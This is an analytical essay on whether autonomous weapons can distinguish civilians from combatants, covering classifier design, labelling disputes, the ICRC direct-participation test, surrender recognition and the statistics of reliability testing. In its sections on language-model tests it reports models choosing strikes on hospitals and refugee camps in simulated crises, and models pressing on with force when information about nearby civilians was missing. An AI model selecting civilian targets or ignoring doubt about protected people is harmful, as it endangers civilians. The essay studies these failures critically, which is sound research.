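- **A usable definition of a civilian.** A computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write in a programming language, but the programmer has to specify every element, as in a knitting pattern. The law of war offers nothing so precise. The 1949 Geneva Convention requires common sense, and the 1977 protocol says only that a civilian is someone who is not a combatant.
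- **Common sense and awareness of the battlefield.** Even a machine that could tell civilians from soldiers in uniform would lack the reasoning that soldiers use when the evidence is unclear.

Sharkey accepted that within 50 years machines might be able to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones to a limited extent in narrow settings. But he concluded that nobody could rely on them ever applying the rule of distinction as well as soldiers do, and that no research suggested otherwise.

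In 2020, the legal scholar Elliot Winter divided distinction into observation, recognition and judgement. Sharkey's point about sensors concerns the first two, where machines have improved a great deal. Detectors can now often tell one model of tank from another, at least in clear photographs. Sharkey's other points, about definitions and common sense, mostly concern judgement, and better cameras do not resolve them.

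### A class defined by what it is not

Defining civilians as people who are not combatants makes training a program awkward, though the definition is logically workable. A program that could recognise every combatant could also identify civilians by elimination.

Suppose engineers train a network on 10,000 pictures of soldiers and 10,000 of civilians. The network learns whatever features separate the two sets. In the usual design its two scores must add up to 100 per cent, so it has no output for "neither". Then a beekeeper walks past in a veil and overalls, holding a metal smoker with a nozzle. If the training pictures included no beekeepers, the network may put him in either class, possibly with high confidence. The engineers can add pictures of beekeepers, but they will also need welders, film crews and children with toy guns. Soldiers look fairly alike because armies issue them the same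 clothes and weapons, but civilians may have nothing in common except that they are not fighters, so no collection of pictures will cover them all.

The law starts by defining lawful targets. Designing a weapon the same way makes a civilian such as a beekeeper safer, because the weapon holds its fire at anything that does not closely resemble a lawful target.

This design depends on the definition of a combatant, which isn't visual either. A person is a combatant because he belongs to an armed force. A uniform is good evidence of that, but a farmer may wear a camouflage jacket he bought at a market.

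The lack of a written definition does not by itself prevent a machine from learning a category. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, a 2013 article that restates Sharkey's objections, argues that no definition of a civilian can become a "recognition algorithm". That may be true, but machines recognise lorries even though nobody has written a definition of a lorry in terms of pixels. Engineers show a network thousands of labelled examples, and a training program adjusts it until its answers match the labels. The engineers have to specify the training procedure in full, as Sharkey's knitting pattern requires, but they don't have to specify what a lorry is.

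The article takes its title from a warning by Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale. He wrote that programmers who call part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead others and themselves about what it does. He suggested giving it a name like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood. This is good advice for classifiers too, because a network with an output called "combatant" may respond to rifles or camouflage trousers. If the output had a neutral name, a commander would have to ask which pictures the network's makers had used to train it.

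### Can judgement be reduced to rules?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a more general argument in 2015, which *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a blog post about their work, calls the anti-codifiability objection. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To be acceptable in war, an autonomous weapon would have to replicate human moral judgement.
2. Nobody can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules.
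3. A machine can only follow rules.
4. Therefore no machine can replicate human moral judgement, and autonomous weapons are not acceptable.

Burri replies to the first premise that a careful commander can send the weapon only where simple conditions are enough. Distinction is also a narrower task than moral judgment, but the legal rules contain phrases such as "direct part in hostilities" and "definite military advantage", and applying them requires some of the same interpretation as applying moral principles.

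Many philosophers who agree on little else accept the second premise. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill thought human affairs were too complicated for rules of conduct that need no exceptions. *Wishful Mnemonics* quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro's similar observation about war, that rules of engagement often seem vague to soldiers because what they see does not always fit lawyers' distinctions. Arandjelović separates a strong form of the premise, that judgement cannot be reduced to rules at all, from a weak form, that the rules would be too complex to be practical.

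Learning systems make a difference to the third premise. The premise fits Arkin's ethical governor quite well, since people wrote the governor's prohibitions one by one. A trained network contains millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. The computer applies those numbers mechanically, so in one sense they are a rule, but they do not resemble a written rule such as "do not attack hospitals".

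The argument therefore depends on what "rule" means. If a rule is something a person could write down and teach, the second premise is plausible, but the third is false of systems that learn from examples, since a network can store a pattern far too complex for anyone to write out. If a rule is any procedure a computer can run, the third premise is true, but the second becomes the much stronger claim that no computation of any size could match human judgement. Philosophers' failure to write a complete moral code is poor evidence for that claim.

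In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby argues that machine learning only gives the impression that weapons make their own decisions, and that the restrictions of their coding keep them from being full ethical agents. He may be right. But only the answers matter for target discrimination, and a weapon could give the same answers as a careful lawyer without being an ethical agent.

A written ban on attacking hospitals covers every hospital that the machine has identified as one. A network trained only on examples of lawful and unlawful attacks learns an approximation of the ban, which may fail in a case unlike the examples. Engineers can combine the two methods by using a network to recognise hospitals and a written rule to forbid attacks on them. This works best for the parts of the law that are easy to write down.

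### The double-standard reply

Arandjelović argues that critics ask more of machines than of people. His argument depends on his view that moral judgement is hard to reduce to rules because people judge inconsistently. If he is right, it would be odd to disqualify machines for failing to reproduce that flaw.

He also criticises Burri for writing that applying a moral principle "can never be done purely mechanically" because it requires interpretation. He argues that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so interpretation must be mechanical too. This is a good reply to the strong form of the premise, but like the general argument from the human brain, it shows only that a machine could interpret a principle, not how to build one that does.

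The charge of a double standard assumes that soldiers and machines can fairly be compared, which some critics deny. *The Fetishization of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) quotes one of them, Bo, who finds it conceptually "problematic" to compare the abilities of soldiers and machines to comply with the law. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) doubts that machines can fit the law because its framework was built around human capacities and limitations. This argument does not assume that humans are especially good at following the law.

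The same commentary disputes another response to the moral-judgement objection, from Kevin Jon Heller. He thinks the objection fails because it assumes that an autonomous weapon "decides" anything. The commentary replies that the weapons still transform the role of the people who do decide. Even if Heller is right, his point wouldn't help an engineer much, because the weapon's output has to match the legal categories whether or not the weapon decides.

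Arandjelović's explanation also creates a difficulty for his own side. A machine that learns from examples learns from people's answers, so if people judge inconsistently, the examples will be inconsistent too.

### One photograph, two lawyers

Suppose engineers ask two military lawyers to label a photograph of the man in jeans with his rifle as either "lawful target" or "protected", and the lawyers disagree.

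Two people looking at the same photograph of a man may disagree about the facts. One thinks he is on his way to join an attack, and the other thinks he is guarding a shop. The photograph doesn't show his legal status, so both are guessing. An hour of video or a report from a neighbour might settle it.

Two lawyers labelling a photograph of a man may agree on all the facts, and even that there is a 70 per cent chance he is a fighter. They will still label it differently if the first applies the Norwegian test, under which a target need only be more likely than not a lawful one, and the second applies the "reasonable certainty" that France and Spain require. A sharper photograph would help only if it changed their estimate of that chance.

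If the engineers train the network on only one lawyer's labels, it learns that lawyer's reading of the law. If they use both lawyers' labels, the usual training method pushes the network towards an output of 50 per cent for that picture. This figure is the share of the lawyers who would have approved the attack, but a commander might mistake it for the probability that the man is a fighter, which both lawyers put at 70 per cent.

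It also limits measurement. Suppose the lawyers label 100 photographs and agree on 80. On each of the other 20, any answer the machine gives will match exactly one of them, so its average score against the two lawyers cannot exceed

80 + (20 ÷ 2) = 90 per cent.

If two lawyers agree on a share *a* of the cases, a machine's scores against the two of them can average at most (1 + *a*) ÷ 2. If they agree on 80 per cent of cases, a machine that copied one lawyer perfectly would score 100 per cent against that lawyer and 80 per cent against the other, an average of 90 per cent. Neither score would measure how often the machine was right about the law, and it would get credit for repeating any mistake that both lawyers made.

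One remedy is to label a picture "lawful target" only when both lawyers say so. This fits the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. A weapon trained this way would fail to recognize some lawful targets and tend not to attack in disputed cases. The policy is sensible, but it doesn't settle which disputed targets are lawful. It also makes the weapon less useful against fighters in plain clothes, where disputed cases may be common.

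Another remedy is to label facts and leave the legal judgments to people. The labels might be "carries a rifle" or "has fired at troops", and lawyers would decide which combinations of facts justify an attack. Sari breaks target verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target legally, and establishing which person or object it is. Labelling facts keeps the legal characterisation separate, so engineers can test the machine on questions with firmer answers.

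Some of those answers come later, for example if troops capture the man and learn that he was a policeman. That would establish who he was, but not whether soldiers would have broken the law by firing, because the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Labelling pictures by who people turned out to be would therefore produce a different dataset from labelling them by whether an attack would have been lawful. A designer who wants to protect civilians has reason to prefer the first dataset, though a lawyer reviewing a commander's decision needs the second.

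Objects that are military by nature, such as missile sites, are much easier to label because lawyers aren't needed to classify them. *SAMChat* (2025) presents a small model that analyses satellite pictures, along with a dataset of 318 images of 129 surface-to-air missile sites and further images of civilian areas in cities around the world. The civilian labels are less certain because they cover industrial scenes with "no obvious military presence", and from above a factory that makes shells can look like one that makes tins. This uncertainty hardly matters for finding missile sites, but it would matter if someone took the civilian label to mean that a building was protected from attack.

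### Testing common sense on the law of war

Sharkey's claim that machines lacked common sense predates large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions about the law of war. Researchers have tested whether these models can also apply that law.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes experiments in which eight models received 322 prompts designed to elicit violations, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians or using prohibited weapons. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and the best, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused more than 98 per cent. Some explained which rule the request would break. But these were overt requests, and it is easy to see that advice on killing civilians is unlawful.

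GPT-4o did worse when it was not told that an action was a crime. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each, one model played six nations over 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per nation each turn from a menu of 30. The menu included strikes on military sites, on infrastructure with both military and civilian uses, and on five civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Gemini chose at least one civilian target in about 17 per cent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and LLaMA in about two thirds.

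The menu named every target, including the civilian ones the models chose, so the models did not have to recognise anything. This suggests that a model can have the knowledge to classify a target correctly and still fail to act on that knowledge. The rates depend heavily on the set-up. Half the actions on the menu involved force, which Drinkall thinks may have encouraged aggression. There were also no human players for comparison, so it is unclear whether people would have done better.

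*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of more recent models, turned real conflicts since 1945 into 136 written scenarios, with the names removed, and asked nine models to plan a course of action. The scenarios contained legal difficulties such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 handled the highest share of these difficulties lawfully, at 92 per cent, and identified 90.4 per cent of the legal constraints that applied. Three large models with publicly available weights each handled between 75.6 and 82.2 per cent of the difficulties lawfully.

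These results count against Sharkey's claim that machines lack the reasoning needed to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. A model that reads a page about an unfamiliar battle and identifies nine in ten of the legal constraints is doing much of what he said machines could not do. The results are weaker evidence against his claim about battlefield awareness, because the model worked from written scenarios in which someone had already identified relevant details, such as the hospital.

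A model that scores 92 per cent also commits many violations. If a mission raised ten legal difficulties and the errors were independent, the model would get all ten right only about 43 per cent of the time. Across all the models, 27 per cent of the violations involved protected sites and 19 per cent involved indiscriminate attacks on civilians. The largest group, 38 per cent, involved disproportionate force, which is a separate legal question from distinction.

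Small models that could run on a weapon's own hardware did far worse than large ones. The three that Li and colleagues tested on a gaming laptop scored between 31 and 38.5 per cent and took about half a minute per decision. Compressing them to save memory made them faster but made their decisions even less lawful, and the weakest model's score fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. This looks like an engineering barrier, since large models already perform better and small ones may catch up.

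The models' response to missing information is more worrying for target discrimination. When the researchers deleted more than 40 per cent of a scenario's sentences, the models often didn't become more cautious or ask for clarification. If the troop numbers remained but the information about nearby civilians didn't, they frequently just compared the numbers. The law, by contrast, presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

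### Who marks the answers?

The *WARBENCH* scores also depend on a ground truth. Military lawyers broke the legal principles down into checklists, and three of the nine language models being tested used the checklists to mark every answer.

To test this, the researchers compared five models' verdicts on 27 scenarios with the consensus of human experts. With a checklist, the models agreed with the experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average. When they had to form their own legal opinion, agreement fell to 71.1 per cent, and they wrongly judged 20 per cent of the lawful decisions unlawful, compared with 6.2 per cent with the checklist. The sample is small. The published rates imply that only 13 of the 27 decisions were lawful, so one changed verdict moves a model's error rate on lawful decisions by almost eight points.

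A checklist removed more than half of the disagreement between the models and the experts, which suggests that lawyers can put much of the law into a form a machine can use. But people had to write the checklist, and the models applied it to written plans. An item such as "the target is not a protected site" is easy to check in a plan that mentions a clinic, but much harder to check from drone footage that shows only a flat roof.

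Models that accept images as well as text might close some of that distance. According to Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, most tests of such models use pictures that fit ordinary expectations, so a model can do well by relying on what usually goes together and making little use of the picture. They built a test from images that deliberately violate expectations, so that the model has to use what the image shows. Such expectations are part of what Sharkey meant by common sense, and war produces many scenes that violate them. An ambulance nearly always carries patients, but a soldier who sees men unloading mortar shells from one has to set that expectation aside.

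## Can a machine recognise surrender, injury and hostile conduct?

Civilians lose protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it when they surrender or pass out from a wound. Their clothes and equipment may stay the same, so a weapon that targets people has to recognise what they are doing. Critics have argued that this requires common sense, human emotion or something close to mind-reading.

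### A man digging beside a road at night

The treaty does not define a "direct part in hostilities". In 2009, the ICRC published guidance with three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

1. The act is likely to harm a warring party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects.
2. The act causes this harm directly, which the ICRC takes to mean in one causal step, or is an integral part of a particular operation that does.
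3. The act is designed to cause the harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another. Lawyers call this the belligerent nexus.

Suppose that at two in the morning a drone's heat camera detects a man digging beside a road that army convoys use. Whether soldiers may attack him depends on why he is digging:

| What the man is doing | Enough harm likely? | Caused directly? | Belligerent nexus? | Lawful target? |
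|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burying a bomb meant for the next convoy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Burying a bomb meant for a neighbour in a family feud | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hiding insurgents' rifles, with no particular attack in view | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Clearing a blocked irrigation channel | No | No | No | No |

The guidance doesn't discuss this man, but it has similar examples. It treats planting a homemade bomb as direct participation, assembling one in a workshop as indirect participation, and hiding weapons as general preparation. It treats crimes unrelated to the conflict as a matter for the police. A sharper camera might distinguish a bomb from a blocked channel, but it might not distinguish the insurgent from the feuding neighbour, who could bury the same bomb in the same way.

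Whether soldiers may attack the man also depends on timing. His participation begins when he sets out to plant the bomb and ends once he has put his tools away and gone back to ordinary life. On the ICRC's reading, soldiers may attack him on the walk home but not at home the next day. If he fights continuously for an armed group, however, he is no longer a civilian, and they may attack him the next day too. A picture of him digging doesn't show whether he is a civilian or a continuous fighter for such a group.

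The ICRC says that belligerent nexus concerns the objective purpose of an act, not the person's motives. The test is whether an observer could reasonably perceive the act, in the circumstances, as designed to help one side by harming the other. The observer has to rely on objectively verifiable facts and presume that the person is protected if there is doubt. A man who plants a bomb because insurgents have threatened him can still lose his protection. The experts whom the ICRC consulted agreed almost unanimously that nobody can reliably determine a civilian's personal motives during a military operation.

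Sensors can in principle collect the facts that determine whether an act is hostile, which makes the machine's task easier than it first appears. But some of those facts may be far from the act itself. For example, refugees who block a road while fleeing remain protected, but civilians who block it to delay an army while insurgents withdraw may not. A camera above the road might record much the same crowd in both cases. To tell them apart, an observer would have to know what the people are running from, or who is escaping behind them.

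The test is also disputed. Krebsbach (2017) argues in *Totality of the Circumstances* that it gives far too much weight to humanitarian concerns over military necessity. Even the ICRC's experts could not agree on whether building a homemade bomb might sometimes count as direct participation, so a machine has no agreed answer to learn in such cases.

### What counts as surrender

DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, a guide from a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces, divides surrender into the attempt, the other side's processing of it, and its completion. A weapon has to recognise the attempt, because a soldier who has left cover with his hands up is very easy to kill.

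*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) argues that recognising surrender requires recognising three intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, he intends the enemy to see this, and he intends to make it so plain that an enemy who failed to see it would be negligent or unreasonable. The last intention matters because surrender works rather like a promise. A soldier who sincerely gives the sign in the right circumstances has surrendered, and the enemy may no longer attack him.

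The sign for surrender varies between kinds of forces. Tank crews usually turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag while its crew comes on deck, and warships use flags and lights. Aircraft have no widely agreed way to surrender in air combat. Sparrow thinks robots could plausibly learn the signs that tanks, ships and submarines use. He expects far more trouble with infantry and irregular fighters in towns or jungle, where the robot would have to detect that someone has dropped his weapon, left cover and raised his hands, and interpret this in context.

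Sparrow argues that recognising surrender is difficult for a machine, but he sees "no reason, in principle" why one could not do it, given that people can. In 2015, he expected the problem to last perhaps several decades, partly because computers were bad at recognising objects while moving, in natural light and through smoke. Machine vision has improved since then, although the detectors tested on the STORE footage still had trouble with people seen from the air. The need to recognise intentions is not a fundamental barrier either. Unlike the man with the bomb, who wants to look harmless, a surrendering soldier wants the enemy to understand him, which should make him easier to recognise. The machine could still miss a sign that is obvious to a person but absent from its training data, such as a pale sock waved by a soldier who has nothing white.

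Some weapons may not need to recognise surrender. Sparrow gives the example of a torpedo, which can take up to 40 minutes to reach a distant ship. If the ship surrenders after the launch, its sinking is a tragedy but not a war crime, because it was a lawful target when someone fired at it. A weapon that searches a wide area for days is more likely to encounter people who have surrendered, and nobody has checked the particular targets it attacks. Sparrow thinks using such a weapon might breach the ban on ordering that there be no survivors. That depends on whether the ban obliges armies to keep surrender possible or only forbids them from deliberately ruling it out.

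### Surrenders to robots in Ukraine

Russian soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to machines, but where the reports are clear, a person was controlling the machines. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes two soldiers who put up their hands in the summer of 2025 and followed orders from Ukrainian ground robots and drones, which a pilot was controlling from miles behind the front. The unit's commander said it was the first time that ground robots and drones had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry, a claim that is hard to corroborate.

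A video from early 2026 shows three soldiers leaving a shelter with their hands raised, taking off their equipment and lying down in front of a ground robot with a machine gun. One of them is bleeding. *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers* (Kohlmaier, 2026) reports that the robot has AI-supported targeting but is built for a human to operate from a safe distance. The video comes from the manufacturer, nobody has independently verified it, and it is unclear whether Ukrainian soldiers were nearby.

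The largest claim is from this October. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report that Ukraine captured more than 250 Russians, by Kyiv's own count, in an operation that used robots dropped behind enemy lines and armoured vehicles full of explosives. The German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung reports in *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) that the robots were remotely controlled.

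None of this tests whether a machine can recognise surrender by itself. But if an operator can recognise a surrender from a robot's video and what he knows about the mission, a machine with access to both should have enough information to do the same. The reports are poor evidence of how often recognition fails, because a manufacturer is unlikely to publicise a case in which its drone killed a soldier as he raised his hands.

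### False surrenders and uncertain wounds

Soldiers sometimes pretend to surrender to attack an enemy who has lowered his guard. This is a form of perfidy, the illegal abuse of the law's protections to gain a military advantage. An attacker who reasonably concludes that a surrender is false may still fire. Sparrow therefore thinks a robot must distinguish sincere surrenders from false ones, which he considers much harder than recognising a sign of surrender. Otherwise, enemy soldiers could raise their hands whenever a drone arrived and pick up their rifles when it left.

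Suppose two soldiers come out with their hands up, and one has a pistol under his coat that he plans to use. A scanner might detect the pistol. But if he plans only to pick up his rifle again later, there may be no physical difference between the two men that any sensor could detect. A human captor would have the same problem. Sparrow points out that even if soldiers seem to have faked a surrender before, the robot would have to be confident both that the earlier surrender was false and that the soldiers have the same intention now.

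A robot can hold its fire and keep watching whether a surrender is real or false. It will sometimes lose the advantage or be destroyed, but it won't kill anyone who has surrendered. That tradeoff is reasonable when only the robot is at risk. It is harder to accept when soldiers are approaching to take the prisoners, because a false surrender could get them killed.

Surrendering to a small drone is also complicated because it cannot take anyone prisoner. Sparrow thinks that if no troops are near enough to collect the soldiers who surrendered, they may be entitled to rejoin the war after a reasonable time. Their surrender would not have been a trick, but the other side might come to regard every surrender to a machine as one.

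Injury raises a similar problem. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* describes a hypothetical sentry robot that has shot an intruder once. The man on the ground may be stunned by the blast, faking an injury, slightly wounded, or too badly hurt to be a threat. The robot might needlessly shoot him again. Human Rights Watch concludes that the case demands human judgement, but a human guard watching the motionless man through the same camera wouldn't know his condition either. The guard would have to wait, call out or go closer. A robot could do the same, with less risk that fear would lead to a second shot.

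### Do intentions take emotion to understand?

Human Rights Watch claims more generally that robots could not assess people's intentions because they lack human qualities. One way to determine what someone intends is to understand their emotional state, which the organisation says only a soldier with emotions can do. It quotes Guarini and Bello, who say that a system without emotion could not predict what others will feel or do "based on its own states", because it has no emotional states.

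Its example is a mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can identify with her fear and recognise that the family is harmless. A robot might register only two armed people and a third running towards it.

Because of the phrase "based on its own states", the argument rules out only one way of predicting what the mother will do, which is imagining oneself in her place. A vet can learn to recognise when a horse is in pain without knowing what it is like to be a horse. In the example, an observer could tell that the family is harmless from the children's size, the plastic guns and the mother's words, without feeling fear. A machine would need to recognise toys and understand speech in a noisy street, which may be very difficult, but a lack of emotion does not make it impossible. Emotion can also cause mistakes, since a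 terrified soldier may fire at the toy guns.

Human Rights Watch also argues that if a child points a real gun at a soldier, shooting the child may be lawful, but the soldier might think of his own children and look for another way to respond. This is a reason to want human soldiers in war, but it concerns mercy towards someone they may lawfully attack. It doesn't show that a machine would misidentify the child.

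### Situations that nobody can specify in advance

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent 20 years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, has an argument that does not depend on emotion. In a briefing paper for a UN meeting in Geneva, Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A rule for people, such as the rule of distinction, does not specify everything needed to apply it. It relies on people's ability to work out whether the situation in front of them is one that the rule covers.
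2. A machine can act by itself only if its designers have unambiguously specified the conditions for each action.
3. Nobody can specify the conditions of combat in advance, particularly since opponents work hard to defeat any assumptions about how they will behave.
4. So nobody can encode the rule of distinction in a weapon that selects human targets.

Soldiers call the ability in the first step situational awareness. A sergeant who tells his men to fire only on people who threaten the patrol relies on them to recognise a threat. Because the order doesn't list every kind of threat, it can work in situations he hasn't foreseen.

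The second step is the weakest. Like the argument that judgement cannot be reduced to rules, it applies much better to a program with hand-written rules than to a network that learns from examples. Suchman anticipates this reply in a footnote, saying that learning algorithms still depend on data in specified formats, whereas people can draw on an open-ended range of information. But data in a fixed format can still show things nobody anticipated. A video camera records only coloured dots, and those dots can show a wedding, an ambush or something its designers never imagined. The footnote is stronger as a point about information the machine never receives. If the best clue is the smell of diesel on a man's clothes, a robot with only a camera cannot detect it, however much it learns from images.

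Suchman says her argument rests on evidence, not principle, but she concludes that the problem is unsolvable. Her evidence could show only that nobody had solved it by 2016. It is also out of date, since the *WARBENCH* results show some progress in applying rules to situations that a model's makers did not specify. But those situations came as written descriptions, and much of what Suchman means by situational awareness is picking out the relevant details in a real street. She also says that the people who want to build the weapons bear the burden of proof, which seems right even if the problem is solvable.

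### Two men and one picture

Suppose two men of the same build, wearing the same clothes and using the same kind of spade, dig at the same spot beside a road on successive nights. One is burying a bomb for the next convoy and the other is clearing an irrigation channel, but a drone's camera high above produces the same reading, *x*, for both.

As with the covered lorries, any fixed program must give both men the same answer. Choosing at random does not help. If the program fires with probability *q* whenever it receives *x*, then

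chance of killing the farmer + chance of sparing the bomber = *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1.

Lowering one of these errors raises the other by the same amount. A person who had only the same reading as the program would face the same trade-off. Anyone who does tell the men apart reliably must have other information.

The limit therefore applies to anyone who has only *x*, human or machine, and better information may remove it. The hardest case is an intention that a person has not yet acted on, but a weapon doesn't need to detect it. A civilian who has decided to plant a bomb tomorrow, but has done nothing about it, is not yet taking part in hostilities, so a weapon may not attack him for that decision. Once he sets out with the bomb, his actions give a sensor something to detect, even if the drone overhead misses it.

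### Getting better information

Suppose that over the years 100 men dig beside the road at night. Ten are burying bombs and 90 are farmers clearing channels. At first the two groups look the same on camera, so firing at all the men would kill the 90 farmers.

If the drone waits ten minutes, it may see nine of the ten bombers lower something into the hole and cover it. But nine of the farmers do the same because they are laying pipe, so half of the 18 men who now look suspicious are farmers. The drone then warns them by loudspeaker, much as in DARPA's URSA programme. Six of the nine suspicious bombers run away, and so do three of the nine farmers, because the warning frightens them. Attacking everyone who ran would kill three farmers and six bombers, and miss the other four bombers.

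That is far better than killing 90 farmers, but a third of the people attacked would still be innocent. The army might next send a robot to look in the hole, which would put only the robot at risk. If it finds a bomb, the army can stop the convoy. But by then the man may have reached home and put away his spade. On the ICRC's reading, if he is a civilian, he would have regained his protection from attack, so soldiers could try to arrest him but could not attack him for planting the bomb. Waiting can therefore save a farmer and the convoy, but the army may lose its chance to attack a bomber lawfully.

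Local knowledge can help without any waiting. If the village shares its water by turns and some farmers have theirs at night, a man with a spade at two in the morning is nothing unusual. If nobody there goes out after dark, the same picture is much more suspicious, because he is more likely to be burying a bomb. An army could give the drone a timetable of the water turns, but somebody would first have to realise that it mattered, and Suchman doubts that designers can anticipate this kind of thing.

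Soldiers can also question people nearby. A patrol with an interpreter might ask a field's owner and check his answer with a neighbour. People lie, especially to armed strangers, but even a lie provides information if someone can check it. A robot with a microphone and a language model could ask the same questions, though villagers might be less willing to talk to it.

Sparrow considers another approach, in which troops would switch on radio beacons to surrender to a machine. These might work for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but insurgents are very unlikely to carry them. If armies stopped recognising other signs of surrender, a regular soldier who lost his beacon would also be unable to surrender to an autonomous weapon.

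Arkin's point that a robot does not need to defend itself is most useful when waiting or looking more closely would settle the question, as with a man lying still on the ground. A soldier's knowledge of a place is more useful when an act looks innocent and its meaning depends on other people, as with a lookout using his phone. An army can combine the two by sending a robot close to the danger while someone who knows the area watches through its camera. This requires a working radio link. If the enemy jams it, the robot can still wait, but it no longer has the help of someone who knows, for example, why a man is digging.

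## How much testing would show that a weapon is reliable?

A robot that waits, warns a man and looks into the hole he dug may attack fewer farmers than one that fires at once, but an army still has to find out how many it would attack. The obvious method is to test the robot on people whose status is known and count its mistakes.

### Three thousand trials without a mistake

Suppose a weapon misidentifies each civilian it examines with the same unknown probability *p*. In each trial, testers show it a civilian and record whether it would have fired. If the trials are independent, so that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a mistake is

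(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A weapon that misidentifies one civilian in 1,000 would get through 100 trials without a mistake about 90 per cent of the time, so a clean record of that length shows very little. A common standard is to ask for a record so long that a weapon with an error rate of *p* or worse would achieve it at most 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression above equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

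*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*,

because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Conversely, *n* clean trials give a 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate of about 3/*n*. Doctors call this the rule of three and use it for complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that observing no events does not mean there is no risk.

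Showing that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one civilian in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials if it makes no mistakes, and more if it makes some:

| Mistakes during the test | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

A weapon that meets the requirement can easily fail such a test. One that misidentifies one civilian in every 3,000, a third of the permitted error rate, has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a mistake. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same kind of bound to learned control programs, notes that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

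The testers also have to set the length of the test in advance. If they plan 3,000 trials and add 1,700 only when the weapon makes one mistake, they give it a second way to pass. A weapon that misidentifies one civilian in 1,000 would then pass nearly 8 per cent of the time instead of 5.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for bounding the chance that the next trial will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The bound stays valid however often developers check the results and decide whether to continue. The method builds on a 1953 estimate, which divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of trials. If six kinds of failure have appeared exactly once each in 3,000 trials, the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind is about 6 in 3,000. The method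 still requires that the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use, or differ from them in known ways.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software decades ago. A critical system typically had to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli calculated that one copy of a system that just met this requirement would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

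In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, gave a simple rule for an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a 10 per cent chance of running another 9,000. Researchers have concluded that even if engineers achieved the extreme reliability that aircraft need, nobody would know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

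A weapon may not have to meet such a strict standard. Littlewood and Strigini themselves point out that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk if human surgeons fail often enough, which resembles Arkin's argument about soldiers. An army can carry out 3,000 trials, enough to show an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 if the weapon makes no mistakes. But at that rate, weapons that examined a million civilians during a war would misidentify about 1,000 of them. Reducing the expected number to one would require an error rate of one in a million, and showing that rate would take about three million trials without a mistake.

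Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to safety*. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, they would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, showing that they were safer would take about 5 billion miles, or 225 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

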